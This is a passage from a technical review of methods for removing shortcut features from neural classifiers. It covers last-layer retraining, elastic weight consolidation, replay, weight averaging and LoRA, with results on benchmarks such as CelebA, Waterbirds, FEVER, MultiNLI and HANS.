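On CelebA, the composition of the repair set matters far more than its size. LaBonte and colleagues used half of the validation data for retraining. Worst-group accuracy was 41.9% when they used all 9,934 images of that half in their natural proportions, and 88.1% when they used a balanced subset of about 370 of them. The larger set included the same images of blond men as the smaller one, but they made up only 1% of it.

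The examples should also be new to the network. A balanced repair set drawn from CelebA's training data has 5,548 images, over seven times as many as one drawn from the validation set, yet it gave the 80.7% mentioned above, compared with 88.3% for the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the network having already trained on the blond men in the larger set, so the features it computes for them no longer resemble those it computes for new blond men. When the researchers left the blond men out of the initial training, the same kind of repair set gave 89.0%.

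Doubling the size of a balanced set seems to add little on the image benchmarks. LaBonte and colleagues used subsets half the size of those in the table, and their worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% in the table, and 91.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9%. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, at 68.3% compared with 74.7%. The two research teams also fitted the last layer differently, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

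LaBonte and colleagues isolated the effect of balance by keeping the size of the repair set fixed. They started with a balanced set and replaced some worst-group examples with other examples of the same class. For CelebA, they replaced some of the 92 blond men with blond women.

| Share of worst group kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
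| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

With only 23 blond men, retraining on CelebA achieved about three-quarters of its full gain. On CivilComments, it achieved nearly all of the gain with hardly any worst-group examples, which again suggests that the gain comes from the balance between classes. On Waterbirds, using a quarter of the worst-group images brought almost no gain, and using the smallest share made the network worse than before. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the decline to the tiny sample, which had fewer than ten worst-group images. They report that the first quarter of the worst-group data brings 67% of the gain on average, but the figures in their table average 56%. The MultiNLI figure means little because the full gain there is under 1 point.

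Kirichenko and colleagues varied the total number of examples on ImageNet-9, which has about 45,000 training images from ImageNet in nine broad classes. They kept a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet frozen and fitted a last layer to growing numbers of images in which each object appeared on a random background. In a second version, they added an equal number of original images. Without any such training, accuracy was 86% on random backgrounds and 92% on objects against black, which also suggests that the frozen network already had features for the objects. Retraining clearly improved accuracy in both tests and on objects pasted onto paintings. With the original images mixed in, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that the background helps predict the class in those photographs.

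On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, even using all 45,000 images produced only a small gain, because the difficulty comes mostly from other causes.

The retrained network still used the background. It chose the background's class over the object's in 14.8% of the random-background test images before retraining, 11.2% after retraining, and 11.7% after retraining with original images mixed in. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the background, but removing the shortcut completely would probably have lowered the figure further.

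### Why retraining works

LaBonte and colleagues first questioned whether the groups have to be balanced, because labelling groups is expensive and a developer may not know what the shortcut is. They compared four treatments by worst-group accuracy. The first row is for training the whole network on the combined training and held-out data, with balanced classes.

| Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
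|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Held-out data as they come | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Balanced by group | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing by class alone was enough on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Waterbirds is a special case, because each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water in its validation data. On CelebA and MultiNLI, balancing by group was clearly better.

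LaBonte and colleagues then tried the method without any extra data. They set aside 5% of the training set, trained the network on the other 95%, and retrained the last layer on the 5%, balancing the classes both times. Compared with class-balanced training on the full training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments and from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA. It hardly changed on Waterbirds and fell by 3 points on MultiNLI. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

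Hill and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later looked for the cause. They first considered neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point late in training. The majority group would largely determine that point, so the original last layer would suit the majority. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a last layer fitted to them might treat the groups more equally. To test this, Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of feature variation within classes to variation between classes. It did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and was similar on training and held-out data.

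They also reasoned that logistic regression, if trained long enough, approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and that this boundary might be fairer to small groups. In their experiments, the last layer was still far from that boundary after ten times the usual training. A group's margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

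Balance between groups explained the results better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the initial training data and the retraining data, keeping the amount of data fixed. They found that retraining hurt when its data were less balanced than the original data. At the same ratio, training the whole network and retraining only the last layer gave similar worst-group accuracies. These accuracies were closely correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments (above 0.9 on average) but less consistently on CelebA, where one of the five correlations was 0.35.

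Class balancing also explains most of the gain from retraining the last layer on data with the original group proportions. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by drawing examples of the rare class more often. Hill and colleagues found that this works badly for training a whole network on CelebA and CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy can collapse as training goes on. Retraining only the last layer avoids this problem, so part of its advantage came from a weak baseline. Without class balancing at either stage, the retraining never brought a clear improvement on any of the four benchmarks.

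Group balance does not explain all the results. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which Hill and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that the best mixture for that dataset contains more of the majority groups. The choice of examples also matters. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer on at most 500 held-out examples, chosen because the network's predictions on them differed most from those of an earlier version of the network. This gave 83.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, about 3 points below balancing by group, although blond men made up only 2% of the chosen examples.

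On CivilComments, they also chose the examples that the network got most wrong. The worst group made up 51% of this repair set, compared with 24% when they chose by disagreement, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.7% compared with 79.1%. Examples with the largest errors may be mislabelled or too hard, and the retrained layer classified fewer than 1% of them correctly.

### Whether the last layer is enough

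Le and colleagues doubt that retraining the last layer can remove a shortcut completely. They tested deep feature reweighting on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Because they had no real counterexamples, a common problem in medical data, they pasted patches onto malignant images. Their repair set had 240 images, 60 from each group.

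| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the repair. Afterwards, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%. Much of the rise seems to come from a general shift towards predicting "malignant", as expected when malignant lesions are 12% of the training data and half of the repair set. On images without a patch, the average accuracy of the two classes rose by only 2.4 points.

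Before the repair, pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions did not change the network's accuracy, although it should have lowered it sharply if the network associated patches with benign lesions. After the repair, pasting a patch raised accuracy on these images by 13 points. Pasted patches may look different from photographed ones, in which case the new last layer could have learned to treat them as a sign of cancer.

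Le and colleagues also mapped the image regions that individual features respond to. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and the new last layer kept some of these features. They conclude that the repaired network still relies partly on the shortcut, but caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not apply to other datasets.

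Retraining the last layer can still work when a feature mixes lesion and patch, because that layer adds features together. If one feature responds to both and another responds only to the patch, subtracting the second from the first can leave a signal for the lesion alone. The repair fails only if no weighted sum of the features separates lesion from patch, which can't be determined by examining features one at a time. A feature that stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch appears would be harder to correct, since the missing information would have to come from other features.

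Earlier layers may contain useful features that the last layer lacks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tested this in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* by choosing the most useful features from every layer and fitting the new classifier to those. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, another set of skin images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between training runs, and the 88.6% on CelebA barely exceeds the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. Most of the features chosen on HAM10000 came from the later layers, and Hameed and colleagues saw similar patterns on the other two datasets.

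Kirichenko and colleagues tried retraining more of the network on the balanced set. Retraining the last two layers was no better than retraining only the last, and retraining the whole network from scratch reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 35.6%. The from-scratch result is weak evidence about the quality of the features, because a few hundred images are far too few to train a whole network. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a method from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, is a fairer comparison. It trains every layer on the full training set and gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. In published results that LaBonte and colleagues collected, its worst-group accuracy was within 2 points of deep feature reweighting on all four benchmarks. Frozen features are therefore probably not the main limit on these benchmarks, even on MultiNLI and CivilComments,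 where much of the gap remains.

Retraining the last layer helps less when the network has learned the core feature poorly, as with the vehicles in Dominoes. Texture is a more realistic example. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by surface texture more than by shape. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images with altered textures followed shape in 81.4% of cases where the two cues conflicted. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on the same 1.2 million images, the network relied more on shape than before but did not get close to 81.4%.

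## Experiments comparing ways to limit the loss of in-distribution accuracy

Developers who update more than the last layer need another way to preserve the network's original accuracy. They can penalise changes to important weights, continue training on the original data, average the old and new weights, or update only some weights. The fairest comparisons apply several of these methods to the same failing classifier with the same repair set.

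### Five treatments of a fact-checking classifier

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) compares ways to limit the loss of in-distribution accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The classifier reads a claim and sentences from Wikipedia, then decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information. The wording of the claim is a shortcut. RoBERTa labelled 61.5% of examples correctly from the claim alone, compared with 33% for guessing.

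The counterexamples came from an existing set of 1,420, in which every claim appears with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it, so the label can't be predicted from the claim's wording alone. Thorne and Vlachos used about 700 for repair and the rest as the challenge set. They left some classifiers unrepaired, merged the repair set into the original training data for others, and fine-tuned the remaining ones on the repair set alone, with or without a penalty on changes to the weights. The accuracies below are averages over five seeds.

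| Treatment | BERT, FEVER | BERT, challenge | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with an L2 penalty | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Merging | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

Plain fine-tuning closed BERT's whole gap but lowered its FEVER accuracy by 8.1 points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced that drop to 4.7 points, but accuracy on the challenge set was 2 points lower than with plain fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, it reduced the FEVER drop from 5.6 points to 3.0 and lowered challenge-set accuracy by 1.4 points relative to plain fine-tuning. The L2 penalty reduced the FEVER drop by about 1 point for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa.

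Merging left FEVER accuracy unchanged. On the challenge set, it improved RoBERTa by 8.7 points and BERT by only 4.5, compared with 12.7 and 12.3 for plain fine-tuning. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the modest gains to dilution, since the repair examples were less than 1% of the merged data. RoBERTa may have needed fewer of them because it had more pretraining, which would fit Warstadt and colleagues' findings. Repeating the 700 examples or giving them extra weight might have helped BERT, but the comparison doesn't include either.

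For BERT, consolidation gives more correct answers overall than merging only if at least 44% of inputs resemble the counterexamples, and for RoBERTa only if at least 53% do. Few developers expect that many, so merging looks better here for anyone who has the original data and can do another full training run.

### How elastic weight consolidation works

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises:

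L(θ) = L_repair(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- L_repair(θ) is the ordinary loss on the repair set, which is small when the network gives the correct labels a high probability.
- θᵢ − θᵢ* is the distance that weight i has moved from its value before the repair. Squaring it makes large movements disproportionately expensive.
- Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's predictions on the original data depend on weight i. To calculate it, the developer runs original examples through the network, measures how fast the log-probability of each correct label changes as the weight changes, squares those rates and averages them.
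- λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. At zero, the method is plain fine-tuning.

The penalty estimates the increase in loss on the original task. After the original training, the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero. Moving one weight slightly then raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change, and Fᵢ approximates the curvature. If one weight has 100 times the Fisher information of another, it can move only a tenth as far for the same penalty. An L2 penalty sets every Fᵢ to 1, so it restrains unimportant weights as strongly as important ones.

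The approximation ignores interactions between weights and becomes less accurate as they move further. The penalty may also protect part of the shortcut, which would help explain the lower challenge scores. Weights that carry the shortcut reduce the loss on the original data, just as weights that carry the core feature do, so both can have high Fisher information.

Thorne and Vlachos repeated both methods with many learning rates and, for consolidation, many values of λ, because a single pair of scores cannot show whether consolidation is better than fine-tuning less. For the same improvement on the challenge set, consolidation lost less FEVER accuracy than plain fine-tuning. It also lost 3.9 and 1.6 points less with the two versions of ESIM that they tested.

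The method needs only some of the original data. Thorne and Vlachos used 2,000 FEVER examples to estimate the Fisher information, which took about 25 seconds for BERT or RoBERTa on one graphics card. Fine-tuning on the 700 repair examples took 2 minutes 20 seconds. Tuning takes much longer, because they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and λ with five-fold cross-validation. At that speed, the 150 training runs would take about six hours. They chose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out parts of the repair set and ignored FEVER accuracy. Selecting on the average of both scores, as Richardson and colleagues did, would probably have led to a smaller loss of FEVER accuracy.

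### How much of the loss comes from a missing label

Every example in the repair set is either supported or refuted, so none has the label "not enough info". Thorne and Vlachos attribute the loss of FEVER accuracy to this change in the labels. A third of FEVER's test examples have the missing label. If BERT had stopped using it but was otherwise unchanged, it would have lost about 29 points. It lost 8.1 points, as it would if it mislabelled just over a quarter of the "not enough info" examples that it used to get right. The missing label could therefore account for the entire loss, but the published figures don't break the errors down by label.

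Their experiments with ESIM on MultiNLI support the same conclusion. Plain fine-tuning on the antonym stress test, where every example has the same label, reduced MultiNLI accuracy to just above chance. Fine-tuning on the numerical reasoning test, whose labels are less skewed, lowered it only from 77.9% to 75.4%. With consolidation it fell to 76.8%, but the network needed more examples to learn the challenge.

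A network that stops predicting a class after fine-tuning may still have the features to recognise it. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on drawings and sketches from half of the classes, then tested them on the same kinds of images from all of the classes. Accuracy on the classes absent from the fine-tuning data fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. But when the choice was restricted to those absent classes, the networks were more accurate than before fine-tuning. Accuracy had fallen mainly because the fine-tuned networks scored every absent class too low compared with the classes in the fine-tuning data.

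Mai and colleagues corrected this by adding the same constant to the scores of all the absent classes. They estimated the constant in two ways, neither of which used data from those classes. The first raised accuracy on the absent classes to 30.5% and lowered accuracy on the other classes from 81.3% to 80.3%. The second raised accuracy on the absent classes to 54.0% but lowered accuracy on the others to 60.1%, so the trade-off between the two depends on the constant.

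A fact-checking classifier would need only one constant, for "not enough info", which a developer could choose without further training by checking accuracy on a sample of FEVER. The constant might not recover all the lost accuracy, since Mai and colleagues saw more damage when they used Adam, a popular training algorithm, with badly chosen settings. Adding examples with the missing label to the repair set is an even simpler precaution.

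### Replaying original examples

Replay mixes original training examples into the fine-tuning data, in any proportion. Román Jaimes, for instance, avoided most of the accuracy loss on SNLI by using equal parts original and new examples.

A small proportion can be enough to prevent severe forgetting. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a language model with 250 million weights, to solve equations and measured how its accuracy on MultiNLI changed.

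| Share of MultiNLI in the training examples | MultiNLI accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.0 | 3.1 |
| 0% | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| 6.2% | 83.8 | 11.7 |
| 12.5% | 84.5 | 11.7 |
| 25% | 85.6 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 86.2 | 12.0 |

Without replay, most of the drop occurred in the first 1,000 training steps. The final accuracy of 16.5% is about half what random guessing would give, so worse inference alone doesn't explain it. The model writes its answers as text, and it may often have written something other than one of the three labels. If so, replaying a few examples that show the expected answer format would prevent much of the collapse, and replay would seem more effective here than it would be for a classifier with fixed labels.

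The 6.2% share still amounted to about 26,000 MultiNLI examples per pass through the maths data. Reynolds kept all the maths examples in every run, so the equal mixture took twice as many training steps as maths alone. MultiNLI accuracy rose above its starting value because the model was still learning that task. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the mixtures mean little.

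Training on equations doesn't conflict with training on sentence pairs, but in a shortcut repair the original examples reinforce the shortcut that the new examples are meant to remove. Increasing the share of original examples protects in-distribution accuracy but weakens the evidence against the shortcut, as happened with BERT when Thorne and Vlachos merged the data. The best proportion for the maths model is therefore a poor guide to the best one for a repair.

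### A claim that larger networks avoid the trade-off

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) took networks already trained to answer SQuAD questions and fine-tuned them on mixtures of SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD. They tried several proportions with ELECTRA-small, the 14-million-weight network used in earlier repair studies, and then one proportion with ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million weights. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched a correct answer.

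| Network | Adversarial share | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Before repair | 78.2 | 54.0 |
| Small | 10% | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Small | 20% | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Small | 30% | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| Small | 50% | 44.9 | 45.6 |
| Base | Before repair | 85.5 | 68.9 |
| Base | 20% | 90.0 | 88.4 |

With a 20% share, the small network lost 15.3 points on SQuAD, while the larger one gained 4.5. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small network lacked the capacity to learn both kinds of question and that a larger network removes the trade-off.

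That conclusion depends on the training and test data being separate, and there are strong signs that they overlapped. The training mixture included 1,779 adversarial examples. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'*, the version the paper used has 3,560 examples and no training portion. The error analysis of the unrepaired small network covers all 3,560, and the paper doesn't describe splitting them into training and test sets.

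Even a random split would have put versions of the same question in both the training and test sets. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) collected up to five distractor sentences for each of 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, so the same question, passage and answer recur with different distractors. If a question has four versions and a random half of the file is used for training, then for each version in the test half, there is about a seven-in-eight chance that the network has trained on another.

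The ordinary questions raise the same problem. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report training on 10,570 SQuAD examples and testing on SQuAD's development set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists 87,599 training examples and 10,570 development examples. If these are the same 10,570, the networks trained on the questions used to test them, including the original version of every adversarial question. Memorised answers would then explain why the larger network improved on both tests, since larger networks can usually memorise more.

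Overlap does not explain why the small network got so much worse. When half the training mixture was adversarial, the network scored lower on adversarial questions than it had before the repair, which suggests a fault in the training rather than a trade-off. In Chen and Tanrikulu's study, the same kind of network lost only about 2 points on SQuAD after training on 700 random adversarial examples. The claim about capacity needs a new test that keeps all versions of a passage on the same side of the split.

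### Hard examples from the original data

Developers can also look for counterexamples in the data they already have. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) did this without specifying the shortcut. They trained a simple classifier that ignores word order and recorded which training examples it got right after each pass. An example was "forgettable" if the classifier got it right and later wrong, or never got it right. On MultiNLI, 63,390 of 392,703 examples were forgettable.

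The forgettable examples tend to contradict the known shortcuts. In MultiNLI as a whole, word overlap between the two sentences averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, the averages are 0.26 and 0.30, so entailments have slightly less overlap than other pairs.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MultiNLI and then again on the forgettable examples at a lower learning rate. As a control, they ran the same second round on 63,390 random examples instead.

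| Second round of training | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 |

Extra training was not the main cause of the improvement, since random examples raised the HANS score by only 0.7 points, compared with 7.6 for the forgettable ones. The repair closed 35% of the gap and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.3 points. Part of the improvement may come from a general shift away from answering "entailment". The unrepaired BERT already gave most valid inferences in HANS a higher entailment probability than the invalid ones, but both probabilities were so high that the usual 50% threshold did not separate them. After the second round, 50% was about the best threshold.

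The loss of in-distribution accuracy varied between tasks. On Quora question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT lost 1.9 points on the original data and gained 14.3 on a challenge set with high word overlap. On FEVER, its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.1% on the original data and by 2 to 3 points on two challenge sets like the one that Thorne and Vlachos used. The original FEVER data have all three labels, which may partly explain why accuracy on them didn't fall as it did in Thorne and Vlachos's experiment. But the challenge gains were also much smaller, and the FEVER experiment had no control using random examples, so extra training could have caused the rise in original accuracy.

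The order of training matters. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh BERT on the 63,390 forgettable examples alone, it reached 68.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 79.9% for the same number of random examples. A set that has many difficult examples and partly reverses the usual cues is a poor choice for initial training, even if it is useful later.

This approach requires the full original dataset and a simple additional classifier, but no new labels. It works only if the original data contain enough counterexamples to the shortcut and the simple classifier has learned that shortcut. The word-based classifier did not help with shortcuts based on the hypothesis alone, so Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained another classifier on only the hypotheses. Fine-tuning on that classifier's forgettable examples raised BERT's accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0% on MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only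 classifier gets wrong.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer who has already fine-tuned a network can move it part of the way back. The simplest method sets each weight to

θᵢ = (1 − α) θᵢ(old) + α θᵢ(new)

where α = 0 gives the old network and α = 1 the new one. It takes no further training and no original training data, though the developer needs test examples of both kinds to choose α. One repair run is enough to try as many values as desired.

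Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSFT* on Qwen3-14B, a language model they had fine-tuned on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Fine-tuning raised its biology score from 6.6 to 32.1 but lowered its average on general tests from 83.2 to 73.6. At α = 0.4, the averaged model scored 19.1 on biology and 83.1 on the general tests, so it kept about half of the improvement with almost no loss on the general tests. At α = 0.2, the biology score was only 8.3, so the benefit is not proportional to α. Because a network's output depends non-linearly on its weights, a developer has to measure the averaged model's results rather than predict them from the original and fine-tuned models' scores.

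Averaging can also fail, because a network halfway between two good ones may not be good at either task. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of training language models to retrieve items by generating their identifiers, reports very severe forgetting of ordinary language ability. Of the methods it compares, only those that averaged the weights repeatedly during training achieved useful scores on both language and retrieval. Repeated averaging stops the network from drifting far between corrections, but the developer must choose how often to average before knowing the result. A repair on 700 examples involves far fewer updates than *ORBIT*'s training, so a single average at the end is more likely to work.

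### Updating only part of the network

Developers can freeze most of the weights and train the others. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes an original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

In BERT, W may be a 768 × 768 matrix, which has about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so training changes only 12,288 numbers. This saves memory, and a developer can restore the original network exactly by removing the correction.

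Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT on four language tasks in turn and measured how much accuracy it lost on the earlier ones. The average loss was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning, 15.5 with elastic weight consolidation and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA had the lowest average accuracy at the end, 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 67.0% for consolidation. Always choosing the most common label would score about 60% on these four tasks. LoRA may therefore have lost so little accuracy because it hadn't learned much to begin with, and ranking the methods by forgetting alone would be misleading.

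Pandey also froze different parts of BERT. Training only the top two of its twelve layers, with 86.5% of the weights frozen, still lowered in-distribution accuracy by 14.8 points. Training only the top layer lowered it by 13.2 points. Freezing that layer's attention weights as well, which brought the frozen share to 95.1%, reduced the loss to 5.2 points. Freezing all twelve layers, which is close to last-layer retraining, reduced it to 3.1 points. These results come from three seeds, and the same doubt applies to them, since a network with fewer trainable weights may also have learned less.

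Even when LoRA learns the new data, it does not reliably prevent forgetting. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on the biology data, its general average fell from 80.6 to 67.0 with full fine-tuning and to 63.5 with LoRA. LoRA also learned less, scoring 32.1 on biology compared with 37.3 for full fine-tuning. A correction with few trainable parameters can still change the network's output a lot.

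*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) combines adapters with a penalty much like elastic weight consolidation, applied only to the adapter weights. The method estimates the importance of these weights from a small sample of substitute data, which helps when the original training data are unavailable. It improved the balance between learning and forgetting on Llama 3.2, though the penalty's strength still needs tuning.

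### Protection for closely related skills

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it on a million English and Spanish sentence pairs and measured two kinds of forgetting. The general score averages eight tests of abilities such as maths, coding and knowledge. The instruction score measures whether the model still follows instructions about how to translate, such as using a formal tone, a particular grammatical gender or fewer characters. Translation quality was nearly identical for all the fine-tuned versions below.

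| Method | General score | Instruction score | Needs beyond plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 71.1 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 | |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 35.3 | 10,000 general examples, a copy of the old weights, tuning of λ |
| Replay of general examples | 60.0 | 34.5 | General examples and more training steps |
| Replay of 800 general and 1,600 instruction examples | 60.6 | 67.0 | Examples of each skill to protect |
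| Weight averaging | 61.5 | 36.8 | A second fine-tuned model and tuning of the mixture |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 33.2 | Tuning of the rank and learning rate |
| Freezing the bottom four layers | 54.3 | 32.5 | A choice of layers |

The weight averaging here combined the translation model with a model fine-tuned on general and instruction examples, not with the original model. Freezing four layers was slightly worse than using no protection.

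Elastic weight consolidation limited the general loss to 1.7 points but barely reduced the loss on translation instructions. Estimating the Fisher information from instruction examples did not help either. Scholz and colleagues suggest that training on translations barely affects the weights behind maths and coding, so a penalty can easily keep those weights near their original values. They suggest that the same training constantly pushes on the weights that control how the model translates, and that a fixed penalty is too weak to hold these in place. They did not measure how far individual weights moved, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

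If they are right, shortcut repair is one of the harder cases, because the repair examples and the original ones belong to the same task, and the original accuracy often depends on the weights that have to change. This would fit the results on FEVER, where consolidation prevented less than half of the accuracy loss for both BERT and RoBERTa.

Replaying instruction examples preserved most of the skill that would otherwise have been lost, but only under narrow conditions. Examples about grammatical gender did not preserve control of formality. When the replayed examples worded their instructions differently from the test, the instruction score fell from 67.0 to 33.7, about the same as with plain fine-tuning.

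## Tests of whether the repair extends beyond the targeted examples

A repair can be as narrow in its effects as replay was for the translation model. A network that does well on held-out counterexamples may have learned the core feature, or only surface patterns in the repair set's sentences. Held-out examples from the same source cannot distinguish the two, because the same patterns work on them. On the numerical stress test, for instance, a network could do well by using three rules about "more than" and "less than" without doing arithmetic.

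Researchers use three kinds of test that can:

- Withheld subtypes: they repair the network with some kinds of counterexample and test it on others that break the same shortcut.
- A second challenge set: they test on counterexamples that someone else wrote or that a different method produced, so the wording habits differ.
- Other shortcuts: they check whether the network now depends more on a cue that the repair set left alone.

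The mildest version of the first test withholds individual words. In Geiger and colleagues' negation experiment, BERT reached 90.0% on pairs with new nouns, but there were only six such nouns, and "dog" accounted for 88 of the 200 pairs. Success also depended on pretraining. When they skipped SNLI and fine-tuned BERT on negated pairs alone, it reached 96.7% starting from pretrained weights but only 62.3% starting from random ones. BERT probably learned what "not" does from the repair, and that a dog is an animal from pretraining.

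### Withheld sentence types

In a harder test with HANS, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new examples from its thirty templates, added them to MultiNLI's training set and trained four networks on the result. BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and ESIM scored 99% or more. Decomposable attention, which ignores word order, got only 26% of the misleading lexical overlap cases right.

After merging, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by 0.3 points for BERT and ESIM, the two networks that learned the new examples almost perfectly. This rise is within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell substantially for the other networks, from 72.4% to 66.0% for decomposable attention and from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN, which processes each sentence as a grammatical tree.

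A network could score 100% by memorising thirty templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six templates out of training and testing on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results.

| Withheld type | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | MultiNLI alone | With the other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | No | 0 | 100 |
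| "Probably the artists saw the authors" | No | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly the lawyers resigned" | Yes | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after "unless" or similar | No | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after "because" or similar | Yes | 100 | 3 |
| Passive premise, roles confused | No | 0 | 0 |
| Passive premise, roles correct | Yes | 100 | 0 |

The adverb results are the most encouraging. Both adverb templates were missing from the training data, but BERT still learned to accept inferences from sentences with "certainly" and reject those from sentences with "probably". However, it rejected nearly every inference from a clause, whatever word introduced it, so its average accuracy over the two clause types fell from 75% before the repair to 51.5% after it.

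The results were worse for passives. In the run without valid passive inferences, BERT failed on sentences that it used to get right every time. The training data still contained invalid passive inferences, such as inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned a new shortcut from these examples, which was to reject every inference from a passive premise.

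Over all thirty templates, BERT's accuracy averages 55% after ordinary training, 100% when the template is in the repair set and 64% when it is withheld, so about a fifth of the gain carries over to withheld templates. For these templates, average accuracy rises from 12% to 56% on invalid inferences but falls from 98% to 73% on valid ones, so some of the improvement comes from BERT rejecting more inferences overall. Each result comes from one run, and HANS scores vary greatly between seeds, so the averages are more informative than any single row.

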